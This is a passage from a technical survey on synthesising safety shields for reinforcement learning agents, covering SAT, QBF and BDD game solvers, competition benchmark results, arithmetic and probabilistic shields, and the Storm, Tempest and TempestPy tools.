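An earlier method translated the BDD loop into QBF directly. Its test after pass $j$ contains $j$ copies of the transition relation and $2j-1$ changes between "for all" and "there exists". The learning version makes many more queries, but each contains one copy and two changes.

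QBF also generalises better, because it lets the environment choose a different move for each state in a group, while the SAT version tests the whole group against the one move $i$ that defeated the original state. This makes no difference in the braking game, where $i=0$ is always the worst case.

Even so, the SAT version was faster on most of the benchmark classes that Bloem and colleagues tested in 2013. The exceptions were adders and multipliers. One likely reason for the SAT version's speed is that it could solve incrementally. QBF solvers depended heavily on a preprocessor to simplify each formula first, and in 2016 no preprocessor could work incrementally.

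Quantifier expansion lies between the two. It replaces "for every action" with one copy of the formula per action, so that a plain SAT solver can handle it. With $m$ control bits there are up to $2^m$ copies. In the braking game, two control bits give four copies, and the copy for braking prevents the first solver from generating (1,2).

Bloem and colleagues found that expanding all the control bits worked best. Expanding only a few and leaving the rest to $U$, which they had expected to work best, slowed the search. Their program shares identical parts between the copies that expansion creates, and gives up expansion if it exceeds a memory limit. For the environment's moves, expanding fewer bits worked better, and the program expands one input bit by default. They report that expansion made the SAT method more than ten times faster.

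### Leaving out unreachable states

A second optimisation gained about as much. It borrows an idea from IC3, a model-checking algorithm that builds up facts about reachable states step by step without computing the full set. When the program generalises a lost state, it may include winning states too, provided that they are not initial and no state remaining in $F$ leads to them.

Suppose the following car starts at rest at distance 7. It can never be at distance 6 with speed 3, because a step at speed 3 leaves a distance of at most $7 - 3 + 1 = 5$. The program may then generalise (2,3) to "distance 2 or 6, speed 3", although (6,3) is a winning state.

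The result is what Bloem and colleagues call a winning area, not the full winning region $W$. A winning area is a set of safe states that contains the initial states and that the system can stay in for ever. A shield built from this winning area has the same masks as one built from $W$ in every state that a shielded run can reach, because the optimisation removes no winning state that such a run can visit. The two shields behave differently only if something outside the model, such as a person moving the car, puts the system into one of the removed states.

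### Guessing the whole region with a template

A solver can also search for a whole winning area at once by filling in a formula template, for example "a conjunction of at most $N$ clauses". Extra Boolean variables determine which clauses are used, which state bits appear in each clause, and which of those bits are negated. With $n$ state bits, this takes $2Nn + N$ variables. One QBF query then searches for values that make the formula a winning area. If there are none, the program raises $N$ and tries again.

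This method solves the timer game almost at once, because "no error and no running timer" takes two clauses to write. The length of the chain does not matter, because the solver only checks whether the finished guess holds.

For shields, however, the first winning area found may be too restrictive. In the braking game, with the car starting at rest at distance 7, one clause is too few. Two clauses suffice, with 26 template variables, but the only winning area they can describe is $\neg e \wedge \neg v_1$, "no error, and speed at most 1". This area has 16 states, while $W$ has 28. A controller built from it never crashes, but a shield built from it would keep the agent below speed 2 even on an empty road.

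Templates also fail when every winning region is complicated. For the smallest of a family of buffer circuits, Bloem and colleagues computed a region with 124 clauses and could reduce it only to 111. Even a template with 100 clauses would need 4,300 variables for this circuit, far more than the solver could handle. If the system cannot win, the method can prove this only once the template is large enough to express every set of states, which takes up to $2^n$ clauses.

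A related method does not fix the shape of the region in advance and uses effectively propositional logic, a fragment of first-order logic. It ran out of memory on quite small instances.

### Working from the initial state

*Solving games using incremental induction*, by Morgenstern and colleagues, adapts IC3 to games. It starts at the initial state, whereas the learning method starts at the errors. As Bloem, Könighofer and Seidl summarise it, the method determines the rank of the initial state, which is the number of steps within which the environment can force an error. For each bound $k$, it keeps a set that contains every state of rank at most $k$, and possibly others. If these sets don't settle a state's rank, the method examines the state's successors first.

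Suppose the braking game starts at (3,3) and the car ahead stands still. The environment cannot win in one step, because the controller can brake to (1,2). To rule out a win in two steps, the method has to show that (1,2) is not lost in one step, which holds because the controller can brake again to (0,1). At the next bound, the controller brakes to (0,0), where the car can stand still forever. But from (2,3), braking leads to (0,2), which is lost in one step, so (2,3) has rank 2.

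If the sets for two successive bounds are equal, extra steps no longer help the environment. The controller can then stay outside the set forever, so the states outside it form a winning area. Because the set may include states from which the controller can still win, a shield built this way can be stricter than necessary, as can one built from a coarse abstraction.

Because different methods do well on different problems, Bloem and colleagues run several in parallel threads in their tool, Demiurge. One thread runs the learning method, another tries templates for 20 seconds at a time, and a third runs a reimplementation of the method of Morgenstern and colleagues. The threads exchange clauses as they find them. In the 2013 tests, which combined only variants of the learning method, two or three threads were mostly between 2 and 37 times as fast as one. Most of the gain came from combining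 complementary methods and solvers, and only part from the additional processor cores.

Later work has also used solvers' proofs to guide the search. In *Causality-Based Game Solving*, Baier, Coenen and colleagues (2021) use Craig interpolation to find subgoals. A subgoal is a set of moves, at least one of which must be made before one player can reach its goal. Given two formulas that contradict each other, Craig interpolation produces a third that follows from the first, contradicts the second and uses only variables they share. If the safety player wins, its strategy avoids one subgoal and permits everything else. How much freedom this leaves an agent depends on the subgoal. For example, a car at rest must start moving before it can crash, and a shield that avoids that subgoal would keep the car parked.

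### Integers and real numbers

All the methods so far need a fixed number of bits. If distances are arbitrary integers or real numbers, the game has infinitely many states, and the loop that removes lost states may never finish. No algorithm can solve all such games. *How to Win First-Order Safety Games* (2019) proves that two-player safety games are undecidable even in monadic first-order logic, where relations have only one argument and the logic itself is decidable. A suitable invariant, which serves as a winning area, can still prove that a particular game is safe.

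Several tools look for such a set by learning. *Learning-Based Synthesis of Safety Controllers* (2019) presents a machine learning framework for games on infinite graphs. SAT-Synth and RPNI-Synth, two of the tools tested in *Parameterized Synthesis with Safety Properties* (2020), learn a finite automaton that describes a winning set, and a teacher checks each proposed automaton. A third, DT-Synth, takes games written in linear integer arithmetic.

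For shields, Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, take a different route and turn the infinite game into a finite one. Their specifications are temporal formulas whose basic statements can be arithmetic, such as $y \le x$. In their running example the environment chooses an integer $x$, the system answers with an integer $y$, and two rules apply at every step:

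- if $x < 10$, then $y > 9$ at the next step;
- if $x \ge 10$, then $y \le x$ now.

Only three statements matter here, $x<10$, $y>9$ and $y \le x$. What counts about a value of $x$ is which combinations of the other two it leaves open to the system:

| Value of $x$ | $y>9$, $y \le x$ | $y>9$, $y>x$ | $y \le 9$, $y \le x$ | $y \le 9$, $y>x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at most 8 | no | yes | yes | yes |
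| exactly 9 | no | yes | yes | no |
| at least 10 | yes | yes | yes | no |

The infinitely many values of $x$ thus reduce to three environment moves, and those of $y$ to four answers. An arithmetic solver computes this table, and an ordinary Boolean synthesis tool solves the finite game. Rodríguez and colleagues suggest computing the winning region with AbsSynthe, which uses BDDs.

At runtime, the shield finds the row for $x$ and the column for the agent's $y$. Suppose $x$ was 5 and is now 10, and the agent proposes $y = 11$. The first rule requires $y > 9$ and the second requires $y \le 10$, so the shield replaces 11 with 10. If several values are allowed, a solver can choose the one closest to the agent's proposal.

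Leaving out the first row reduces the computation needed for the abstraction. Choosing $x \le 8$ never helps the environment win, since $x = 9$ leaves the system fewer responses, so the smaller game has the same winner. However, the shield becomes stricter. When $x = 0$ and there is no obligation from the previous step, $y = 2$ is safe, but the shield treats $x = 0$ like $x = 9$ and overrides $y = 2$.

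Rodríguez and colleagues also describe a shield built from a single winning strategy. The shield accepts the agent's number only if that number falls into the column the strategy has chosen. It interferes more than a shield built from the winning region, but a single strategy is faster to compute.

The abstraction is guaranteed to terminate only if the theory is decidable for formulas of the form "there exist … such that for all …", as linear integer arithmetic and non-linear real arithmetic are. Even then, computing the winning region may not terminate, particularly if the specification also requires something to happen eventually. The strictest version, with one strategy and the fewest rows, always terminates.

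The logic is also limited for physical systems because each arithmetic statement refers to a single moment. It cannot express that the next distance equals the present distance minus the speed, so it cannot describe the braking game with unbounded distances.

### Explaining why no shield exists

Some specifications are too strict for any shield to enforce. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) computes a short series of environment moves that shows why. In one example, $x < 2$ requires $y > 1$ at the next step, and $x \ge 2$ requires $y < x$ at the current step. If the environment plays $x = 1$ and then $x = 2$, the system needs an integer $y$ with $1 < y < 2$ at the second step, and none exists.

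To find such a series, the program writes out $k$ steps of the game as one formula. An unconditional explanation fixes all the environment's moves in advance ("there are moves such that for all answers …"). A conditional one lets each move depend on the answers so far, so the quantifiers alternate at every step. The program can pass the arithmetic formula directly to a solver for quantified arithmetic, or build the Boolean abstraction first and use a QBF solver.

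The tests covered eight industrial specifications in two versions each. Times are in seconds:

| Search | QBF | Quantified arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional, 50 steps | 0.36–0.61 | 0.52–0.88 |
| Unconditional, 100 steps | 8.0–13.6 | 11.4–19.4 |
| Conditional, 10 steps | 341–5,343 (all 16) | 493–7,837 (11 of 16) |
| Conditional, 20 steps | 475–6,563 (8 of 16) | 681–7,029 (3 of 16) |

The QBF times exclude the abstraction, which took another 3 to 7 seconds. With that time included, QBF was faster in only 9 of the 16 unconditional searches at 100 steps. Its advantage is clear in the conditional searches, where the abstraction time hardly matters. The accompanying text gives the usual limit for quantified arithmetic as about 5 steps, which is lower than these results suggest.

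A query in quantified arithmetic may never terminate, whereas each QBF query does once the abstraction exists. An unconditional search that finds nothing is inconclusive, because the environment may need to react to the system. A conditional search gives a definite answer only for $k$ steps. If a shield exists, no value of $k$ will produce an explanation, so the user has to set a limit on $k$.

### Reinforcement learning shields

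Researchers have used SAT solvers to compute shields for reinforcement learning agents that see only part of the state. In 2021, Junges, Jansen and Seshia published a SAT-based algorithm for computing winning regions in such settings, intended in part for restricting a learning agent. Carr and colleagues applied shields of this kind to deep reinforcement learning in 2023.

The other methods in this section are less closely connected to learning agents. Demiurge's published tests use circuits. The shields of Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues are meant for agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, but their arithmetic solver prepares the game and a Boolean synthesis tool solves it. The 2025 work uses QBF to explain why a shield is impossible and does not compute one.

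## How the two kinds of solver compare on the same benchmarks

For their 2016 article, Bloem and colleagues ran 20 solver configurations on the same 350 safety games, almost all from the 2014 synthesis competition. Each configuration had to find a winning strategy or show that none exists, as is true of 40 of the games. It had 10,000 seconds and 8 GB of memory per game, on a four-core 2.66 GHz machine. They tested turning strategies into circuits separately.

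| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| AbsSynthe 2.0 (BDDs with abstraction) | 311 |
| Three combined threads (SAT and QBF) | 307 |
| Plain BDD loop | 281 |
| Best single SAT method (clause learning) | 279 |
| IC3-style method | 209 |
| Best QBF learning method | 197 |

Students wrote the plain BDD tool for a contest in a lecture course, but it reorders its variables dynamically. The best SAT method combines clause learning with quantifier expansion and the optimisation for unreachable states. Clause learning without these two additions solved 224 games.

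The three combined threads solved their 279 easiest games in at most 105 seconds each, while the best single SAT method took up to 9,920 seconds per game for its own 279 easiest. The template method solved none of the buffer games alone, but in the combined tool it sometimes found the final region, even for very large buffers, because it could start from clauses the learning thread had already found.

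### Strengths by type of game

The plain BDD tool and the best SAT method solved almost the same number of games, but often not the same ones:

| Type of game | Games | State variables | Plain BDD | Best SAT | IC3-style | AbsSynthe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 14 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Counter | 28 | 3–31 | 26 | 24 | 16 | 24 |
| Barrel shifter | 10 | 9–129 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Bus arbiter | 27 | 28–76 | 21 | 21 | 3 | 27 |
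| Buffer ("genbuf") | 48 | 21–73 | 48 | 37 | 7 | 48 |
| Factory line | 15 | 20–54 | 12 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Robot and obstacle | 16 | 19–41 | 11 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Hard-disk driver | 16 | 55–326 | 6 | 10 | 16 | 7 |
| Automaton construction ("ltl2dba") | 23 | 44–484 | 18 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Buffer, other encoding ("gb") | 4 | 11,000–23,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplication has no small BDD, so the BDD tools' failures on the multiplier benchmarks were to be expected. A template method with a QBF solver solved all 14 multiplier benchmarks. Barrel shifters, which shift a register by a variable number of places, are also hard for BDDs, but most other methods solved all ten in a fraction of a second.

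BDDs solved every buffer game, but the input files may have favoured them. Bloem and colleagues point out that the buffer and bus games came from input files for Ratsy, a BDD-based synthesis tool, and that these files already contained adjustments to make synthesis efficient. Even so, the best SAT method tied with the plain BDD tool on the bus arbiter and was slightly faster on the games it solved.

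The IC3-style method solved all 16 driver games in a fraction of a second. Each game requires a hard-disk driver that reacts within a set number of steps. Only the most generous of the four limits is achievable, so the environment wins 12 of the 16 games. This probably suits a method that starts at the initial state and looks for a way the environment can force an error.

### Why the number of state variables predicts so little

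The multipliers have no state variables. They are hard because up to 2,450 logic gates connect 32 input bits and 32 control bits in a single step. A 30-bit counter has only 31 state variables and simple rules, but the backward loop needs about half a billion passes. The plain BDD tool solved every counter except the two 30-bit versions, while one template method solved all 28 counters in less than 8 seconds each.

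The "ltl2dba" games have up to 484 state variables, but at most seven input bits and only one control bit. The best SAT method solved most of them in under a second.

The number of state variables also depends on how the game is written. The "genbuf" games describe a buffer with up to 16 senders and have at most 73 state variables. The "gb" games describe the same kind of buffer with just two senders and two receivers, but they come from a different formulation in temporal logic. They have at least 11,000 state variables and up to 1.7 million gates, and nobody solved them.

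A solver's iteration count is also a poor guide to its speed. On an adder for 8-bit numbers, SAT learning without expansion checked 65,000 candidates in 90 seconds, and at 10 bits it ran out of time. QBF learning needed only two iterations on the adders, but each required so much computation that the method solved at most half of the 20 games. The plain BDD tool took at most 0.2 seconds on any of these games.

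### The competition from 2016 to 2018

The safety track of the annual synthesis competition used 234 games in each of 2016, 2017 and 2018, and allowed 3,600 seconds per game on quad-core machines with 32 GB of memory. The table covers the simpler task of deciding whether the system can win. The figures come from *The 3rd Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2016)*, *The 4th Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2017)* by Jacobs, Basset and colleagues (2017), and the report by Jacobs and colleagues on the 2018 contest. Each entry shows the result for a tool's best configuration, followed in brackets by the number of games that configuration alone solved. The bracketed number is based on single-core configurations in the upper part of the table and on all configurations in the lower part.

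| Solver | Method | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One core** | | | | |
| Simple BDD Solver | BDD | 175 (1) | 171 (0) | 165 (1) |
| SafetySynth | BDD | 164 (0) | 165 (1) | 160 (0) |
| AbsSynthe | BDD | 159 (4) | 160 (3) | 157 (8) |
| SDF | BDD | 149 (0) | – | – |
| Demiurge | SAT | 129 (6) | 127 (11) | 125 (18) |
| TermiteSAT | SAT | 97 (4) | 101 (6) | – |
| **Up to four cores** | | | | |
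| TermiteSAT with Simple BDD Solver | both | 180 (0) | 186 (0) | 179 (0) |
| AbsSynthe | BDD | 181 (1) | 177 (0) | 176 (1) |
| Simple BDD Solver | BDD | – | – | 170 (0) |
| Demiurge | SAT | 156 (5) | 161 (1) | 160 (4) |

The organisers replaced some of the games each year, so the slight fall in the single-core totals doesn't mean that the solvers got worse. Demiurge solved four fewer games by the end of the period, even though its code hadn't changed.

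BDD solvers led on one core throughout, but the two kinds of solver differ in which games they can solve. In 2018 Demiurge solved 40 fewer games than the winner, but it solved 18 that no other single-core entry could. TermiteSAT, which explores some of the possible runs and generalises from them, was the weakest entrant by itself, but it won the parallel contest twice when combined with a BDD solver.

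Engineering details also affected the results. Simple BDD Solver solved 12 more games in 2016 than its best version had in 2015, using the same algorithm on the same set of games. The 2016 report attributes this mainly to a newer release of the CUDD library.

### What became of the safety track

*The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)* (Jacobs, Pérez and colleagues, 2022) reports that the track received no new tools or updates between 2018 and 2021. In 2019 the competition moved to a shared computing service, and some old tools could not be carried over because they relied on outdated packages and had no maintainer. The paper attributes the decline in participation to projects ending and doctoral students graduating. The counts above are therefore old and cannot settle which safety solver would be fastest today.

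Development moved to the track for full temporal logic, where a specification can also require that something eventually happens. Strix led every ranking in that track from 2018 to 2021. It turns such specifications into parity games, in which each state has a number and the smallest number that recurs forever determines the winner. Some other entrants still used safety solvers internally. BoSy, for example, limited how long "eventually" may take and passed the resulting safety game to SafetySynth.

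BDDs did well in the new parity-game track, where the BDD-based solver Knor solved 216 of 217 deliberately hard games in 2021, while Strix solved 150. Jacobs and colleagues found that purely symbolic algorithms performed very well on games from practical specifications, but they considered explicit-state solving superior for artificial constructions.

By 2026 a language model could solve more of the temporal-logic benchmarks than the specialised solvers. *Natural Synthesis* (Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues, 2026) compared large models with ltlsynt and SemML, the winner and runner-up of the 2025 competition. Of 1,586 problems, ltlsynt solved 1,297 and SemML 1,295. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a circuit for each problem, or an environment strategy if it judged the specification impossible, and a model checker tested the result. GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 problems at the first attempt and 1,467 after two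 rounds of counterexamples from the checker.

### From circuits to shields

Synthesizing a circuit requires only one winning strategy, but a shield should allow every safe action. In the counter games, the system can win by holding its only control signal at 1 forever. Computing a shield also involves determining when 0 is safe, which requires the winning region. In the related "stay" games, whether a counter advances depends on a complicated multiplication, but the system is always safe if it keeps one particular signal at 0. A shield that enforced this one strategy would be correct but would leave the agent no control over that signal.

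The 350-game experiment gives an idea of how much this changes the ranking, because Bloem and colleagues tested the SAT method with and without its shortcuts:

| What the solver has to deliver | BDD | SAT |
|---|---|---|
| The exact winning region | 281 | 247 |
| A region with the same masks in all states a shielded run can reach | 281 | 279 |
| Any winning strategy, or only the winner | 311 | 307 |

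All six counts include games that the system loses, for which no shield exists. The count of 247 is for SAT learning with quantifier expansion but without the optimisation for unreachable states. The last row gives the counts for AbsSynthe and the combined SAT tool. These tools use abstractions and templates, so neither count shows how many usable shields they could produce.

The competition counts also overstate how useful the solvers are for shielding, because a solver can solve a game without computing the whole winning region. In 2016, Simple BDD Solver solved 175 games with abstraction and 164 without, but only the version without abstraction is guaranteed to compute the whole region. TermiteSAT never computes the winning region, so it provides no masks for the games it solves by itself. AbsSynthe and SafetySynth are more useful because, in the subtrack for complete circuits, both could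 output the winning region along with the circuit to help the organisers check the circuit.

The circuits that Schmitt and colleagues' model generates are also single strategies. A model could instead generate a candidate winning area for a QBF solver to check, but the resulting shield might be too strict, as with templates.

Shields placed before the agent are easier to compute in one respect, because they need no circuit. The combined SAT tool of Bloem and colleagues spent 48 percent of its total time turning strategies into circuits, and the plain BDD tool spent 40 percent.

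Most of the benchmarks are hardware components or translated logic formulas. The ones closest to a learning agent's surroundings are the factory line and the robot that avoids a moving obstacle. On these 31 games, the plain BDD tool solved 23 and the best SAT method solved 8. Jacobs and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2018, when Demiurge fell far behind on both types and on a scheduler for washing tanks that share pipes. This may be because safety in such games depends on relations between numbers, such as the distance between two positions, which can take many clauses to express. For shields on grids and similar discrete worlds, these results favour BDDs more clearly than the nearly equal overall totals do.

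Continuous physical systems are missing from these results. In 2018 researchers submitted games derived from differential equations, including four versions of an inverted pendulum, for the temporal-logic track. Some were so large that translating them into other input formats took more than 20 minutes. The organisers left the whole set out of the contest and planned to post it as a challenge for future solvers.

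## Computing probabilistic shields with Storm and Tempest

A safety game treats the environment as an opponent. If ice makes a car slip once in a thousand turns, the solver assumes that the car slips whenever this would cause a crash. A shield computed this way may block almost every action, and if a fatal slip is always possible, no shield exists. A Markov decision process (MDP) instead gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. The solver then computes a number for each state rather than sorting the states into winning and losing ones.

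### Risk values and thresholds

The risk of an action is the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then always acts as safely as possible. For a horizon of $h$ steps,

$$\mathrm{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,V_{h-1}(s'),$$

where $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $V_k(s)$ is the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within $k$ steps that the agent can achieve from $s$. Value iteration computes these numbers one step at a time. Unsafe states always have the value 1, all others start at $V_0 = 0$, and

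$$V_k(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,V_{k-1}(s').$$

If there is no horizon, the solver repeats this until the values settle.

In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) include an action in the mask if its risk is at most a threshold $\delta$. If no action qualifies, the mask contains only the lowest-risk actions, so the agent can always act, though perhaps not safely.

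For example, a robot follows an icy mountain path. It is either on the path or at the edge, and a run ends when it reaches its goal or falls.

| Position | Action | To goal | To path | To edge | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | fast | 0.8 | – | 0.2 | – |
| Path | slow | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.05 | – |
| Edge | step back | – | 0.8 | – | 0.2 |
| Edge | jump | 0.5 | – | – | 0.5 |

Value iteration gives these probabilities of a fall:

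| Steps $k$ | $V_k$(path) | $V_k$(edge) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.208 |
| 4 | 0.0179 | 0.212 |
| Limit | 0.0217 | 0.2174 |

In the third pass, for example, going slowly on the path gives 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.015, and going fast gives 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the solver keeps 0.015. At the edge, stepping back gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.208, which is lower than the 0.5 for jumping.

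With no horizon, the risks are 4.35% for going fast, 2.17% for going slowly, 21.7% for stepping back and 50% for jumping. A 3% threshold blocks "fast", while a 4.5% threshold allows both actions on the path. At the edge, both actions are riskier than either threshold allows, so the mask contains only "step back".

With a threshold of 4.5%, the total risk can still exceed 4.5%. An agent that goes fast whenever it is on the path falls with probability 1/21, or about 4.8%. The computed risk of "fast" is lower because it assumes that the robot will go slowly if it gets back to the path.

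Thresholds can also be relative to the best available action. The shield synthesis tool Tempest can block an action if its probability of staying safe is below a factor $\lambda$ times the highest such probability in that state. With $\lambda = 0.9$, this allows both actions on the path and blocks jumping at the edge. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) compares the risk of a violation instead. It allows an action if its risk, multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1, is no higher than the lowest risk in that state. A factor of 0.9 blocks "fast", because 0.9 × 4.35% is more than 2.17%. If some action has no risk, this rule blocks every action that has any, unless the factor is 0.

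### What value iteration costs

Each pass visits every transition once, where a transition is a state, an action and a possible next state. With $m$ transitions and a horizon of $h$ steps, the work is proportional to $h \cdot m$. The robot example has nine transitions, so a 14-step horizon takes 126 multiplications. Without a horizon, the number of passes depends on how quickly runs end. If the robot stayed on the path with probability 0.999 at each step instead of 0.5, the values would take far longer to converge.

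An environment that contains both chance and an opponent, such as an unpredictable patrolling robot, can be modelled as a stochastic game. The solver takes the minimum risk over actions in the agent's states and the maximum in the opponent's. A single pass takes about as much computation as before, but the problem as a whole is harder. *PRISM-games* (Kwiatkowska, Parker and Wiltsche, 2017), which describes a tool for solving stochastic games, gives the complexity as polynomial for MDPs and NP ∩ coNP for games. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the games. One reason for the difference is that a linear program can find the lowest risks in an MDP, whereas a game mixes minima and maxima. Turn-based models also have to record whose move it is, which adds states.

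In practice tools use value iteration for both. Kwiatkowska and colleagues measured these times on a 2.8 GHz computer with 32 GB of memory:

| Case study | States | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Team formation | 12,475 | 0.2 |
| | 96,665 | 0.9 |
| | 907,993 | 11 |
| Energy management | 743,904 | 62 |
| | 2,384,369 | 222 |
| | 6,241,312 | 1,055 |
| Investor | 10,868 | 0.7 |
| | 750,893 | 122 |
| | 2,931,643 | 821 |

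They describe the growth as roughly linear in the number of states. That fits team formation, the only one of the three that computes a probability, as a shield does. The other two compute expected rewards, and their running times grow faster than linearly. The largest investor model has 3.9 times as many states as the middle one and took 6.7 times as long.

PRISM-games could handle at most about 6 million states in these tests. It is an explicit-state tool that stores the game as a sparse matrix, which records only the nonzero entries. Extra players affect the solving time only by adding states, because the tool groups all players into two opposing sides.

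### Knowing when to stop

Most tools stop value iteration when a pass changes the values by less than a set tolerance, but the result can then be badly wrong. Suppose that at each step a machine breaks with probability 0.0000005, finishes its job with the same probability, and otherwise carries on. It will eventually break with probability 0.5. The first pass raises the value from 0 to 0.0000005, so a solver with a tolerance of 0.000001 stops there and returns a risk of almost zero.

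Values that start at 0 approach the true risk from below, so stopping early underestimates the risk, and the shield may allow actions it should block.

Sound methods guarantee that the result is within the tolerance, apart from rounding errors. Interval iteration, for example, runs a second sequence that starts at 1 and approaches the true value from above. In the machine example, the two sequences are still almost 1 apart after the first pass, so the solver continues. Interval iteration must first search the graph for states where the agent can stay safe forever and set their values to 0, because otherwise the upper sequence can get stuck above the true value.

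With a finite horizon the problem doesn't arise, since $h$ passes give the exact answer apart from rounding.

### Storm's engines

Storm is a probabilistic model checker, a program that computes the probability that a system satisfies a property. Users describe a model in a language such as PRISM's. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) describes several engines, which differ in how they store the model.

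The sparse engine explores all reachable states and stores the transitions in a sparse matrix, so its memory use is roughly proportional to the number of transitions. It suits small and medium-sized models, including ones with no regular structure.

The dd engine uses multi-terminal BDDs, whose end points can be any numbers, not only 0 and 1. These diagrams often store a model compactly, but Hensel and colleagues report that the usual numerical operations are often slow because they make the diagrams grow. A table of risks needs an end point for every distinct risk, instead of the two that a winning region needs. Two parts of the diagram can merge only if all their numbers match, and value iteration tends to make the numbers differ.

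The hybrid engine builds the model as a decision diagram and converts only the parts relevant to the property into a sparse matrix. Another option first uses decision diagrams to merge states that behave the same way (symbolic bisimulation), then converts the smaller model.

Hensel and colleagues compared the options on 96 benchmarks, with 30 minutes and 12 GB of memory for each. They counted a result as wrong if it differed from the reference value by more than 0.1%.

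| Configuration | Solved | Not supported | Out of memory | Out of time | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 73 | 0 | 16 | 3 | 4 |
| Hybrid | 67 | 11 | 11 | 5 | 2 |
| dd | 40 | 42 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Symbolic bisimulation | 59 | 7 | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| Sparse, sound | 73 | 0 | 18 | 3 | 2 |
| Sparse, exact fractions | 43 | 14 | 27 | 12 | 0 |
| Automatic choice | 84 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 2 |

The low total for dd is mostly due to models it doesn't support. It solved 40 of the 54 it does support, about the same proportion as the sparse engine. Some benchmarks were solvable only with the hybrid or dd engine. The automatic option uses a small decision tree to choose a configuration. The developers trained the tree on results from the same benchmark collection, so 84 may overstate how well the option would do on new models.

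Sound methods needed little extra computation here and halved the number of wrong results. The remaining errors can come from rounding, which only exact fractions avoid, but exact fractions need much more computation.

### What Tempest adds

The 2020 version of Storm did not solve stochastic games and had no command for producing a shield. *TEMPEST* (Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues, 2021) extended its code to do both. The user states the property, the threshold and whether the shield comes before or after the agent. Tempest then runs value iteration and writes out a table. In the paper's sample output, the row for a robot at position (1,0) with another at (3,4) lists "east" with a 0.9 probability of staying safe and "west" with a probability of 1. The shield allows both because the threshold is 0.8.

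Tempest can also compute shields that optimise a long-run average, for example by making a robot take a detour when waiting at a blocked corridor would worsen that average too much. These shields replace the agent's action even when that action is safe.

The 2021 paper tests Tempest on a warehouse where a robot must avoid colliding with others. The floor plans have $n \times 3$ shelves, with $n$ from 2 to 20, which gives games with 5,184 to 186,624 states. The horizon is 14 steps and $\lambda$ is 0.9. A tenfold increase in shelves multiplies the number of states by 36, which is plausible for a model that tracks the positions of two robots.

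Pranger and colleagues give the synthesis times only as graphs. They report that synthesis took the same time whether the shield was placed before or after the agent. They also modelled a comparable safe controller in PRISM-games, and Tempest was faster. The largest warehouse is about 3% of the size of the largest game in the PRISM-games tests, so the experiment doesn't show where Tempest would fail.

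### TempestPy

Until 2026, anyone who wanted to use Tempest with a learning agent had to read its table into their own program. Most reinforcement learning software is written in Python and uses Gymnasium, a standard interface between agents and environments. In June 2026, Pranger and Könighofer presented TempestPy, a Python library that connects Tempest to Gymnasium.

The user supplies a model in the PRISM language and a property, such as the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps. TempestPy computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training. The user can then choose a threshold, such as 0.05. At each step, TempestPy looks up the current state and either passes a mask of the allowed actions to the learning algorithm or replaces an unsafe action. If the model leaves out details of the environment, the user must also write a function that translates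 each observation into a state of the model.

Writing the model is often the hardest part, but TempestPy's developers automated it for one family of environments, MiniGridSafe. It extends MiniGrid, a popular set of grid worlds, with slippery tiles, actions that sometimes repeat, and other agents that follow lists of tasks. One command generates the PRISM model, which is an MDP if the agent is alone and a stochastic game if there are adversaries.

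In the first of two demonstrations, the agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10% chance of slipping on each tile. With thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, shielded agents earned high rewards early and rarely fell into the lava, while the unshielded agent kept falling in throughout training. In the second, an adversary patrols the grid and the threshold is 0. The shielded agent learned to reach the goal and avoid capture, but the unshielded one did not learn to avoid the adversary. Pranger and Könighofer averaged the results over five runs and do not report the size of either model or how long the shields took to compute.

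Tempest now has sound algorithms for stochastic games, which it previously lacked. TempestPy now uses sound methods by default for both MDPs and games, so early stopping no longer makes computed risks too low.

The main limit on size, according to their conclusion, is that all of Tempest's shield computations still use explicit-state models. This restricts shielding to small state spaces, and they plan to add symbolic model checking. The PRISM models are sometimes called symbolic too, but this refers only to the input, which Tempest expands into individual states before solving.

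Symbolic computation may help less with probabilities than with plain safety games, judging by the performance of Storm's dd engine. It should help most when the threshold is 0 and there is no horizon, as in the patrol demonstration. The shield then allows an action only if the agent can avoid a violation with certainty, so the exact probabilities don't matter. The solver can treat every random outcome as an opponent's move and solve an ordinary safety game with BDDs.

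### How Jansen and colleagues cut the model down

Shrinking the model before solving it can matter more than the choice of engine. Jansen and colleagues computed shields for Pac-Man, who collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase him. They first learned how ghosts move by recording their choices in small mazes. With each choice, they recorded only Pac-Man's rough position relative to the ghost, such as near or far, north or south, so that the results would be usable in any maze.

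For one maze, the full model has about $10^{50}$ states, mostly because each dot can be present or eaten. The dots affect the score but not whether a ghost catches Pac-Man. Leaving them out reduces the model to about $10^{12}$ states. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise states that shielded learning scales because it uses only the safety-relevant part of the model.

A model with $10^{12}$ states is still far too large for Storm, so they made further reductions:

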